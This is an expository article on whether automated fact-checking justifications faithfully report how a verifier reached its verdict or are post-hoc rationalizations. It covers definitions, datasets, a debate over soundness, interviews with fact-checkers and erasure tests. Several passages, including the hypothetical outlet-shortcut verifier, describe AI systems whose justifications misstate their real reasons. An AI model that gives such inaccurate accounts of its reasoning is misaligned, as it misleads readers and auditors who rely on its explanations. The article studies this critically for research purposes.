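# Faithfulness of fact-checking explanations versus post-hoc rationalization

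## Verdicts, justifications and the two meanings of "faithful"

An automated fact-checking system takes a claim and returns a verdict on whether it is true, usually Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information, along with a justification, which is a written explanation of the verdict. A justification is faithful if it accurately reports what caused the system to reach its verdict. If the system reached the verdict in some other way and wrote the justification to fit, the justification is a post-hoc rationalization. Readers usually cannot tell the two apart, since a rationalization may cite real evidence, contain sound reasoning and support a correct verdict.

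Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) report in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that a professional can take several hours or days to check a single claim. They add that journalists have to convince readers of their reading of the evidence, because calling a claim false often fails to persuade. Justification is even more necessary for software, because its decisions may come from components whose workings nobody understands.

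### From claim to verdict

Guo and colleagues divide fact-checking into three stages. Claim detection picks out statements worth checking, evidence retrieval finds sources that bear on them, and claim verification produces the verdict and the justification. They prefer the labels Supported and Refuted to True and False because most systems rely on their source, such as Wikipedia or search engine results, without assessing it. A verdict therefore describes the claim's relation to the evidence and only indirectly indicates whether the claim is true.

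*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as FC(c, S) → (l, E), where c is the claim, S is the set of sentences available to the system, l is the label it assigns (the verdict), and E is the part of S that it cites as evidence. This definition does not require l to depend on E. The verifier, which produces l, is now often a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. An LLM's parametric knowledge, which comes from its training rather than its input, may already indicate whether a claim is true before the model receives any evidence.

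*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a current system checks a claim. In its simplest setting, the system searches a store of passages twice, once by matching words and once by comparing numerical representations of meaning. It merges the two rankings, and another model reorders up to 40 candidates. The verifier then reads the claim and at most eight passages. It returns a verdict on the claim, a stance and a confidence for each passage, a list of cited passages, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a free-text justification. Program code then checks this output against rules. One rule accepts a Supported verdict only if the verifier has rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more.

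In one of their cases, the system's final answer matched neither the verifier's reasoning nor the verifier's own verdict. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity, and retrieval found a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The verifier concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but entered Supported in the verdict field. Because no passage supported that verdict, the validation rules replaced it with Not Enough Information.

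This happened repeatedly in a test where the evidence was easy to find. The system returned Not Enough Information for 34 claims that annotators had labelled as supported or refuted. The verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and the rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. For those 18 claims, a justification of the verifier's verdict could not explain the system's final answer, because a rule outside the verifier had produced it. Faithfulness is therefore always relative to a particular decision, and most research on it concerns the verifier's decision.

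### Four forms of explanation

Suppose the claim is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" and retrieval returns three sentences:

- S1: The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to traffic on 19 March 1932.
- S2: The bridge carries trains, cars, cyclists and pedestrians across the harbour.
- S3: The British firm Dorman Long built the Sydney Harbour Bridge.

Only S1 gives the opening date, and the correct verdict is Supported. A system could explain that verdict in several ways. Sun (2026) distinguishes three in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*: highlights, free-text explanations and chains of thought. Text with citations is a fourth.

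A highlighted rationale marks the words or sentences of the evidence that count as the reason for the verdict, in this case S1, or just "opened" and "1932" within it. Some methods find these words by deleting each one and measuring how much the verifier's output changes. Others use attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly one word influences a network's processing of another. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) surveys the field, and most of the explanation methods it covers extract pieces of the input.

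A written justification is free text, for example "The claim is right, since the bridge opened in March 1932." It is easier to read than highlights and can include background knowledge that the evidence lacks. But it is harder to test, because it is not part of the input and so can't be deleted to see whether the verdict changes.

In text with citations, each statement points to a source, so the sentence about March 1932 would cite S1. Some systems write the text first and then search for documents to cite. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) regard such citations as unfaithful by design, because the search happens after the answer is written. A model that writes text and citations together may cite faithfully, but this is not guaranteed.

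A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For the bridge, this text might include a statement that the claim is about an opening date, the date given in S1, a comparison of the years and the verdict Supported.

Sun uses probability notation to show why the order in which a system generates its verdict and explanation matters. A system that predicts and then explains draws its verdict y from p(y | x), where x is the claim with its evidence, and then draws the explanation z from p(z | x, y). Since z does not appear in p(y | x), the explanation cannot have caused the verdict and can at best describe what did. With a chain of thought r, the model first draws r from p(r | x) and then y from p(y | x, r). The reasoning text can now influence the verdict, but the model still has x and may choose the verdict from x alone. Experiments that alter the reasoning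 text can test whether it does.

### Faithful, grounded, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

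Guo and colleagues applied these definitions to fact-checking and separated them from correctness. A verdict is correct if it matches the label human annotators gave the claim. In their account, good evidence helps a system reach a correct verdict, while a good justification reflects the model's reasoning whether or not the verdict is right. If a system wrongly answers Refuted because it misread a date, its justification should include the misreading. Listing the retrieved passages is only a weak form of justification because it does not explain how the system used them.

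Fact-checking explanations make assertions about documents, so we need another term to describe them. A justification is grounded if the supplied evidence supports it, regardless of what the model did with that evidence. Faithfulness instead depends on how the justification relates to the model's internal process. The bridge claim shows how a justification can have one property without the other. In each row below, the verdict is Supported, which is correct.

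| What caused the verdict | What the justification offers | Grounded? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier took the date from S1 | S1, for the opening date | Yes | Yes |
| The verifier recalled the date from training and made no use of S1 | S1, for the opening date | Yes | No |
| S3, which names the bridge but gives no date, tipped the verifier towards Supported | S3, because it names the builder | No | Yes |
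| The verifier recalled the date from training | S2, described as giving the opening date | No | No |

The grounded but unfaithful justification may match the fully faithful one word for word, and a reader who looks up S1 will find the date there in both cases. The difference appears only when the evidence changes. If S1 gave another year, a verifier that relied on it would change its verdict, while one that relied on memory might still answer Supported. The ungrounded but faithful justification is a poor argument, but it is useful for revealing that a verifier accepts irrelevant evidence.

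Wallat and colleagues describe similar cases in question answering. A model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a document that confirms it, or a document about Berlin's nightlife that happens to contain the word. They call both "post-rationalization". Their formal definition of a faithful citation requires that the document be among those retrieved, support the statement, and have causally affected it. This makes grounding a requirement for faithfulness, so the verifier that relied on S3 and reported doing so would fail their definition. Treating the two properties separately distinguishes a system that misreports its reasons from one that accurately reports bad reasons.

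The grounded but unfaithful case occurs in practice. In the experiment by Wallat and colleagues, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, extended an existing method with a control they consider necessary and found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The lower figure is probably the safer guide to how often this happens, although both come from question answering and the rate for fact-checking could differ.

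### When "faithful" means grounded

Much of the fact-checking literature uses "faithful" differently. *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines faithfulness in a footnote as factual consistency between the explanation and the given evidence. Crowd workers compared each sentence of an explanation with the source, looking for nine types of error, such as misrepresented names, invented events and overgeneralization. This method measures grounding carefully, but it doesn't examine the model that wrote the explanation, so the justification that cites S1 for a remembered date would pass with no errors marked.

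*RW-Post* (2026), a study of fact-checking for posts that combine text and images, uses "faithfulness" in the same way. Three annotators scored explanations for forty posts on unsupported reasoning, misused or fabricated evidence, and how well the explanation supported the label. The study equates fewer errors with "higher faithfulness". In the related task of detecting text that departs from its source, *FaithLens* (2025) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for claims that a document does not fully support.

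Other researchers use these terms the other way round. Deng and colleagues call a verdict grounded only if removing the evidence cited for it affects the verdict, which is a causal requirement and so belongs with faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues use "citation correctness" to mean that the supplied document supports the statement, and note that earlier work calls the same property "answer faithfulness". The label on a result is therefore a poor guide to what the researchers measured. It is safer to look at what they compared. Comparing an explanation with a document tests grounding, while comparing it with a model's behaviour or internals tests faithfulness.

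A system can become more faithful in one sense without becoming more faithful in the other. A developer could remove every invented detail from its justifications, and the system might still judge each claim from memory. Some researchers would accept that outcome because they think readers need a sound argument from the evidence, not an account of how the system reached its verdict. But a high grounding score does not show that the system used the evidence it cites.

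### Why every test is indirect

An LLM does not record which sentence determined its verdict. It computes the verdict through arithmetic over billions of parameters, and no single step corresponds to "read the date in S1" or "remembered the date". Asking the model for its reasons produces more text, whose faithfulness is just as uncertain.

Accuracy does not show whether an explanation is faithful either. Deng and colleagues point out that a verifier can score well by recovering memorised facts, and all four versions of the bridge verdict are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human raters cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with rationales marked by annotators also fails, because it measures agreement with what a person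 would have relied on, and the model may have relied on something else.

They also reject inferring faithfulness from how well people perform with a system's help. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented the model's reasoning.

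Deng and colleagues recorded which neurons were most active when an LLM checked claims from supplied evidence and when it checked them from memory alone. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%, and each also contained neurons of its own. This suggests that the two ways of checking differ somewhat inside the network, but it doesn't show which one produced the verdict on a particular claim when both the evidence and the memory were available.

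Researchers therefore intervene. They change the evidence, the explanation or the model, observe what happens to the verdict, and infer from that what the verdict depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions beneath such tests, which they set out without endorsing them:

- The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A verifier that reads S1 and a verifier that remembers the date agree on the bridge claim, so a test has to find inputs on which they disagree.
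- The prediction assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If a trivial rewording of S2 left the verdict alone but moved the highlight from S1 to S3, the highlighting method would look unfaithful.
- The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. It underlies the erasure test, in which researchers delete the supposedly important part and expect the verdict to change. If a fourth sentence also gave the date, deleting S1 might change nothing even though the verifier had used it.

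The model assumption is especially hard to rely on with LLMs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on LLMs' explanations of their own answers, notes that the same model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, and that its explanations can vary too. A verdict that changes after an edit might therefore have changed without it. In fact-checking, Pavlíček and colleagues sometimes got different verdicts from identical requests. A convincing test needs repeated runs, or a control that measures how often the verdict changes without a relevant edit.

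These assumptions are more useful for refuting faithfulness than for establishing it, because one clear counterexample shows that a method is sometimes unfaithful, while a proof would have to cover an enormous range of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They ask for graded measures of how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

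### The datasets

Most of the experiments use a few public datasets, and how each one was built affects what a test on it can show. Annotators wrote FEVER's 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Each claim has one of three labels, and the dataset includes the sentences that support or refute it. Guo and colleagues cite other researchers who found that models trained on FEVER relied largely on telltale words in the claim, so a model's verdict on a FEVER claim may depend little on either the evidence or the model's memory. FoolMeTwice also draws on Wikipedia, but it collects its claims through an adversarial game, which is one of the proposed remedies for such patterns.

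SciFact pairs 1,409 scientific claims with evidence from research papers and uses three labels. AVeriTeC pairs real-world claims with questions and answers drawn from the web, and adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Sun describes DRUID as combining real-world claims with retrieved passages and fact-checkers' verdicts.

Two datasets contain explanations drawn from journalists' work. LIAR-PLUS adds summaries from fact-checking articles to 12,836 statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale. PubHealth has 11,832 public-health claims, each with one of four labels, and Guo and colleagues call it the first dataset to include reference explanations explicitly. Both are useful for teaching a system to write like a fact-checker. But the journalists were explaining their own conclusions, so a model trained to imitate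 them learns to write convincing justifications that may not describe how it reached its verdict.

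## Whether an explanation must be faithful or only a sound argument

A reader who wants to know when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened may not care how a fact-checking system reached its verdict. If the justification points to a reliable document that gives the date, the reader can check it there and needs nothing more. On this view, a justification only has to be a sound argument, meaning that the evidence supports its statements and the statements give good reason to accept the verdict. The opposing view is that it must also be faithful to how the system reached its verdict, because people use justifications to judge how far they can trust the system on claims they will not check.

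### The case for soundness

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, consider cases where an AI system makes a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. They argue that for "a single isolated decision" faithfulness matters less than verifiability, meaning how well the explanation lets the person check that the recommendation is correct.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The system says whether a valid path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who hears only "yes" must solve the maze, trust the system blindly or ignore it. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast. The person can check the path regardless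 of how the system found it, even if it guessed.

Advice that people can check is useful even from a poor adviser. In another of their examples, a system that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right 10% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell when the system is right, they accept those answers and work out the rest themselves. The pair's expected accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, better than either alone. This assumes the person never makes a mistake when checking, which is hard to achieve with most news claims.

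Some fact-checking resembles the maze. Fok and Weld give the example of where Albert Einstein was born, a question that one highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle. The bridge claim can be checked the same way. A faithful explanation, however, may be useless for checking an answer. The weights of a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, describe exactly how it decides, but nobody could use them to confirm that its answer is right.

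Fok and Weld also compared the results of earlier experiments on 29 tasks. Explanations clearly helped people outperform both the AI and their own unaided work in only five tasks, and Fok and Weld judged that the explanations in all five allowed verification. This fits their theory, but they made those judgements themselves, when the results were already public.

### How people justify their conclusions

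Fok and Weld cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argues that people, too, often solve a problem by fast intuition and then justify the answer with slower reasoning. The slower reasoning misdescribes how they found the answer, but it may still show that the answer is right. Discovering a conclusion is separate from justifying it. A mathematician may guess a theorem years before proving it, and the proof is just as valid if it leaves out the guess.

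The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

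Another of their experiments is closer to fact-checking, because the reasons people gave were sensible. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average frequency of the related answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. These statements may well have been true, but they don't account for the effect of the word pairs.

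Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by considering what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing the cause directly. Such explanations are sometimes correct, because the plausible cause is sometimes the real one. But the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't be used to estimate how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life.

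More recent work suggests that people understand their own choices better than earlier studies implied. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. On average, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice, which suggests that they were not simply inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

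The two sets of results are compatible, because Morris and colleagues told participants which attributes to consider, whereas few shoppers would think of shelf position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, rejects the experiment as evidence against introspection, arguing that sceptics have confused knowing one's own decision process with knowing what caused that process. The comparison with people therefore suggests that someone who is wrong about their own reasons can still give a good argument, but that people are not always wrong about their reasons.

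Mercier and Sperber propose in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. If they are right, people who justify a conclusion after reaching it are using reasoning normally, and other people check their arguments by arguing back. But Mercier and Sperber also point out that this kind of reasoning favours decisions that are easy to justify over better ones. A one-sided case does less damage when somebody argues the other side, but the reader of an automated justification usually hears no opposing argument.

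### Evidence the reader never sees

Suppose instead that the maze has three exits and the question is which one has the shortest path from the start. The system recommends an exit and draws a path to it. The person can confirm that the path is valid, but cannot tell whether it is the shortest without finding paths to the other two exits. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest path to every exit would. They did not test this prediction, but it is hard to see how a single path could be enough.

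For many disputed claims, accurate evidence can support more than one conclusion. Guo and colleagues warn about cherry-picking, which is selecting evidence to suggest a misleading trend. Their survey reproduces a PolitiFact check of Donald Trump's claim in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs while Obama and Biden "brought back nothing". PolitiFact counted a gain of 916,000 under Obama and Biden, starting from the recovery after the Great Recession. It called this the fairest comparison if one also ignores the jobs lost under Trump during the pandemic. A justification that started counting from another date could leave a very different impression, even though a reader who checked each figure would find it accurate.

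Faithfulness would only partly solve this problem. If the system's search never found the contrary figures, they played no part in the verdict, so even a perfectly faithful justification would omit them. Readers therefore need some assurance that evidence retrieval was thorough. Faithfulness matters when the system retrieved the contrary figures but the verifier disregarded them. A faithful justification would have to reveal this, while a rationalization could quote only the favourable figures.

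### A shortcut behind sound arguments

The other main objection concerns future errors. Machine learning models sometimes learn a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer on the training data without the model doing the intended task. The telltale words in FEVER claims are an example. A model that uses a shortcut can be accurate for a long time and then fail when the pattern no longer holds.

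A hypothetical verifier receives claims along with the news reports that made them. It ignores the other evidence and judges each claim by the news outlet's name, answering Supported if it learned in training to associate the outlet with accurate reporting and Refuted if it learned to associate it with false reporting. It is right on 90% of claims from familiar outlets. It has no learned association for new outlets, so it is right on only 50% of their claims, no better than chance. A second model then writes the justification by quoting whichever retrieved sentences favour the verdict, and never mentions the outlet.

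If q is the share of claims that come from new outlets, the verifier's accuracy is 0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q, or 0.9 − 0.4q. Suppose that its developers test it on 1,000 claims, mostly from familiar outlets, and that many new outlets then appear:

| 1,000 claims | From familiar outlets | From new outlets | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | 810 of 900 correct | 50 of 100 correct | 86% |
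| After new outlets appear | 360 of 400 correct | 300 of 600 correct | 66% |

The number of errors rises from 140 to 340, although nobody has changed the verifier. Readers could not predict this from the justifications, because the second model can usually find good evidence for a correct verdict, even a lucky one. The 50 lucky verdicts in the test therefore come with arguments as sound as those for the other 810 correct verdicts. When the verdict is wrong, no complete argument for it would be sound, but there may still be a genuine quotation that favours it, and a reader who checks only the quotation would accept the mistake.

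Knowing the real cause of the verifier's verdicts would help a newsroom find many more errors. Suppose its staff can recheck 600 of the 1,000 later claims and correct every error they find. If they choose claims at random, they can expect to find 60% of the 340 errors, or 204, and leave 136 in place. If they know that the verifier goes by the outlet's name, they can recheck the 600 claims from new outlets, which would find 300 errors and leave 40.

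An auditor could discover the problem without an explanation by comparing the verifier's accuracy on familiar and new outlets. But the auditor would have to think of that comparison, and the failures might equally have depended on topic, language, date or claim length. Even a few faithful explanations would show which factor to check, whereas a sound but unfaithful one could suggest the wrong factor. Guo and colleagues consider unfaithful justifications especially problematic when they are used to convince users that a model's predictions are valid.

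Fok and Weld would accept part of this. They think people should rely on a system when they expect it to do better than they would, and that knowing its weak points improves this judgement. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it can go wrong there. Fok and Weld also allow that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do, and they exclude debugging and auditing from their argument. But they doubt that an account of the system's reasoning helps much with the decision at hand, since a system can make a mistake for a reason that looks credible. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to judge a justification by how well it helps with one verdict or with the many that follow.

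### What fact-checkers ask for

For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents about what they would want an automated system to explain. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance journalists. The interviews took place in June and July 2024. Recruitment advertisements on mailing lists, on social media and at a fact-checking conference drew 31 genuine replies and more than 200 spurious ones.

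Each interview took about an hour by video call. The researchers asked participants how they had worked on a recent claim, which automated tools they used at each step, and what they understood about those tools. One researcher coded the transcripts line by line, and all three then grouped the codes into themes. They found no new themes after the eighth interview. Interviews in English with ten volunteers can show in some detail what the participants need and why, but not how common their opinions are in the profession.

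The fact-checkers' own work involves a good deal of justification after the fact. Several struggled to explain how they reach a verdict and spoke of instinct. One Indian fact-checker said that after almost six years his mind recognised misinformation quickly. Participants also acknowledged that a published article leaves out many research steps, which can be chaotic, and presents a straight path to the conclusion. Newsrooms manage this through review. At one Polish organisation the whole team has to agree before an article appears, and an American journalist recalled redoing the fact-check for one story about seven times. The published argument does not have to describe anyone's instinct, because colleagues have tested it against the evidence.

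Participants wanted automated systems to show their work in a similar way. Nine of the ten said the process needs to be explained, and nine said others need to be able to repeat it. The American journalist suggested that a tool might show that it had searched a person's posts from the last 12 months and then narrowed them down with particular keywords. She had less use for a faithful technical account. One tool had linked to a 20-page academic paper about deep learning, which she could not understand even though she was more technical than most journalists.

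The fact-checkers also asked for specific evidence they could inspect, such as the relevant passage in a document, or the timestamps and frames that showed signs of manipulation in a suspicious video. They preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official data, because news reports add interpretation. A list of sources was not enough, because they also wanted to see why the system considered a source relevant and to check that it supported the verdict.

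Percentages were a poor way of expressing uncertainty. One participant asked how a confidence of 65% differed from one of 74%. Another wanted the system to explain its doubt, for instance by saying that an important report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Warren and colleagues add that a system should identify missing information so a fact-checker can ask an expert for it.

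Most of these requirements concern soundness, since someone can repeat a fact-check and confirm the verdict without learning what caused the system to reach it. The demand for a traceable path also involves faithfulness, because a claim in the justification that the system searched 12 months of posts is false if no such search took place. Ordinary software can accurately record searches and retrieved documents, but there is no such record of the verifier's reasons. A justification may therefore be faithful about the search and still rationalize the final step.

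Warren and colleagues recorded faithfulness as a theme in only three interviews, and opinions differed. A Polish fact-checker said that clues she could show her readers would be really useful, even if they did not reflect how the system worked internally. The American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Another Polish participant complained that automated tools offer no grounds for trusting them: "maybe they have a justification, but they do not have a warrant." He wanted a reason to trust the tool in general, which a good argument for one verdict does not provide.

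### Which uses need faithfulness

Auditors and developers need faithful explanations. An auditor wants to know which claims the system will get wrong next, which depends on what determines its verdicts. A developer needs to know what causes an error to fix it. If the invented verifier wrongly answers Refuted and its justification cites a misread date, the developer may spend weeks improving how the verifier handles dates while it continues to judge claims by the outlet's name.

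Faithfulness matters when an organisation lets a system label claims without a person checking each one, because the organisation has to predict how the system will behave on new claims. Test results help as long as new claims resemble the tested ones, and knowing what caused the verdicts helps to identify when they no longer do. Faithfulness also matters to people who want to contest a label. If the justification cites a statistic but the verdict came from the outlet's name, disproving the statistic may change the justification but not the verdict.

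A reader who checks all the evidence for a single claim may not need a faithful justification. They can use the justification as a guide to the sources, look for evidence it left out, and reach their own conclusion. Checking the opening date of a bridge this way takes a minute, but checking a claim about manufacturing jobs under two presidents means repeating most of the fact-check. Many readers will instead open one cited source, find the quoted figure there, and stop.

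## Erasure tests of highlighted evidence

In an erasure test, researchers delete the highlighted words and see whether the verifier becomes less sure of its verdict. Most tests use two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues set out in *ERASER* (2019). Their benchmark combines seven datasets in which annotators marked the rationale for each label. One is a version of FEVER without the Not Enough Information claims.

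### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Both measures start from p(v | E), the probability the verifier assigns to its own verdict v given the claim and all the evidence E. R is the highlighted rationale, and the claim stays in the input throughout.

- Comprehensiveness = p(v | E) − p(v | E without R)
- Sufficiency = p(v | E) − p(v | R)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the verifier's confidence falls when the rationale is removed. A negative value means its confidence rises. Despite the name, a low sufficiency value is good, because a value near zero means the verifier is almost as confident with the rationale alone as with all the evidence. Both measures work for wrong verdicts as well as right ones, since v is whatever verdict the verifier gave.

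The scores depend on how much text the rationale contains, since deleting half a document will usually do more damage than deleting one word. Many highlighting methods also give every word a score without choosing a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results:

(1 / (|B| + 1)) × Σₖ [p(v | E) − p(v | E without Rₖ)], for k = 0 to |B|

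Here B is the set of five sizes, Rₖ is the rationale at size k, and k = 0 is the starting point with nothing deleted. If the five deletions lowered the probability by 0.00, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.33, the average would be 0.48 / 6 = 0.08. Most of that comes from deleting half the text, which the average does not show. The researchers average sufficiency in the same way, keeping the top-scoring words instead of deleting them. For comparison, they also assign random scores to words, because an easily disturbed verifier will show large drops whichever words are deleted.

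### Redundant evidence and ignored evidence

Suppose the evidence for the bridge claim includes a fourth sentence, S4, which also dates the opening to 1932. With all four sentences, a verifier that chooses between Supported and Refuted gives Supported a probability of 0.95. That probability is 0.90 without S1 and 0.94 with S1 alone. The highlight on S1 has a sufficiency of 0.01, which is nearly perfect, and a comprehensiveness of only 0.05.

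The low comprehensiveness could mean that the verifier read the date in S1 and, once S1 was gone, found it in S4. It could also mean that the verifier remembered the date from training and hardly used the evidence. Deleting both sentences would separate the two cases:

| Evidence the verifier reads | Probability of Supported if S4 is a spare copy | Probability of Supported if the verifier remembers the date |
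|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Everything except S1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| S1 alone | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Everything except S1 and S4 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The good sufficiency score is no more informative. If the verifier has memorized the date, it would assign Supported a probability of about 89% when given only S2, which is about trains and cyclists. S2 would then have a good sufficiency score of 0.06. A sufficiency score therefore needs to be compared with the score for irrelevant text.

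In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) found something similar on FEVER with a verifier trained to give a verdict and select sentences as its explanation. The verifier kept its verdict for 85.1% of claims when shown only the selected sentences, and for the same percentage when shown only the sentences it had not selected. They point out that many FEVER examples contain several passages that would each be enough, and suspect that the verifier had also learned misleading patterns. With no evidence at all, it scored 75.6 on F1, a measure of accuracy that balances the labels, compared with 89.3 with the whole input and 26.1 for random predictions. Redundant evidence and the verifier's neglect of the evidence probably both contributed to the result, but the two percentages don't show how much each did.

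### Agreement with annotators

DeYoung and colleagues also compare highlights with human annotators' rationales, but only to measure plausibility, because annotators mark what a person would rely on. A verifier that used a memorized opening date for the bridge would still get full marks for highlighting S1, while one that was influenced by S3 would lose marks for correctly highlighting it as an influence.

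On FEVER, they tested three ways of scoring words for the same verifier, a network built on the early language model BERT. The first used attention weights. The second used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers representing a word. The third was LIME, which removes random parts of the input, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple model to them that shows how much each part mattered. Agreement in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the words annotators marked rank nearer the top.

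| Source of the word scores | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Attention performed almost the same as random scores. It was very slightly better on comprehensiveness, equal on sufficiency and slightly worse on agreement with annotators. LIME did clearly better, but it had an advantage because it finds important words by removing text and observing the output, as the test does.

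Another of their results shows that agreement with annotators is only loosely tied to verdict performance. They trained a model that first selects words and then judges the claim from those words alone, a design covered in a later section. When the model was trained with annotators' rationales, its highlights overlapped with theirs at an F1 of 0.234 and its verdicts scored 0.719. Without those rationales, the overlap was zero and the verdicts scored 0.718.

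Sun compared single highlighted words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases on FEVER and a dataset of sentence pairs. Pairs of phrases, such as a place name in the claim and the matching name in the evidence, did best on most measures and agreed well with annotators, but single words scored highest on comprehensiveness.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting "opened" and "1932" from S1 leaves "The Sydney Harbour Bridge to traffic on 19 March." A verifier trained only on whole sentences may respond unpredictably to this, so the odd wording may contribute to the fall in its confidence, along with the missing year. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, meaning that it falls outside the range of inputs the model was trained on.

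Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual version of this objection is too weak. They argue that, for a particular trained model, removing the words is clearly what lowered its confidence. What it would have done if such inputs had been familiar is a question about a different model.

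Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a highlight to show how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence. On inputs unlike anything in training, however, a network's output also depends on its random initial weights and its designers' technical choices. An importance score based on such outputs partly reflects these factors. Hase and colleagues call it "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

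They illustrate this with a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, researchers replace it with a mask symbol that never appeared in the training data and compare the model's outputs for the two. Suppose the model rates "pleasant" as positive with probability 0.90. If it happens to rate the mask at 0.50, the word's importance is 0.40. Training the same model again from other random weights might give the mask 0.85, and the importance of "pleasant" would fall to 0.05.

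One remedy is to choose the replacement more carefully. Researchers can cut words out, blank their numerical representations, average over possible substitutes, or stop the network from attending to them. Sun also describes later work that disturbs the representations of words without removing them completely. Hase and colleagues found that some replacements produce less unfamiliar inputs than others, but that changing the training helped much more. Their method, Counterfactual Training, trains the model on each example twice, once intact and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, under the same label, so that incomplete inputs become familiar. This reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, including FEVER.

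Two other proposals are to retrain the model after each deletion, or to train a separate model for evaluating explanations. Hase and colleagues object that retraining can only assess large sets of explanations together, and that a separate model may not reveal what the original one relied on. In fact-checking, their own method can reward the verifier for reaching a verdict without the evidence. This happens if the shortened copy of the bridge example has lost the date but keeps the label Supported. The training also has to happen before the test, so the method cannot assess a verifier that is already in use.

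Deleting whole sentences avoids part of the problem. A retrieval system may return any selection of passages, and a verifier trained with the label Not Enough Information has been trained on claims with inadequate evidence. An input without S1 is therefore fairly ordinary, and the verdict should change in a predictable direction.

### Optimising highlights for the test

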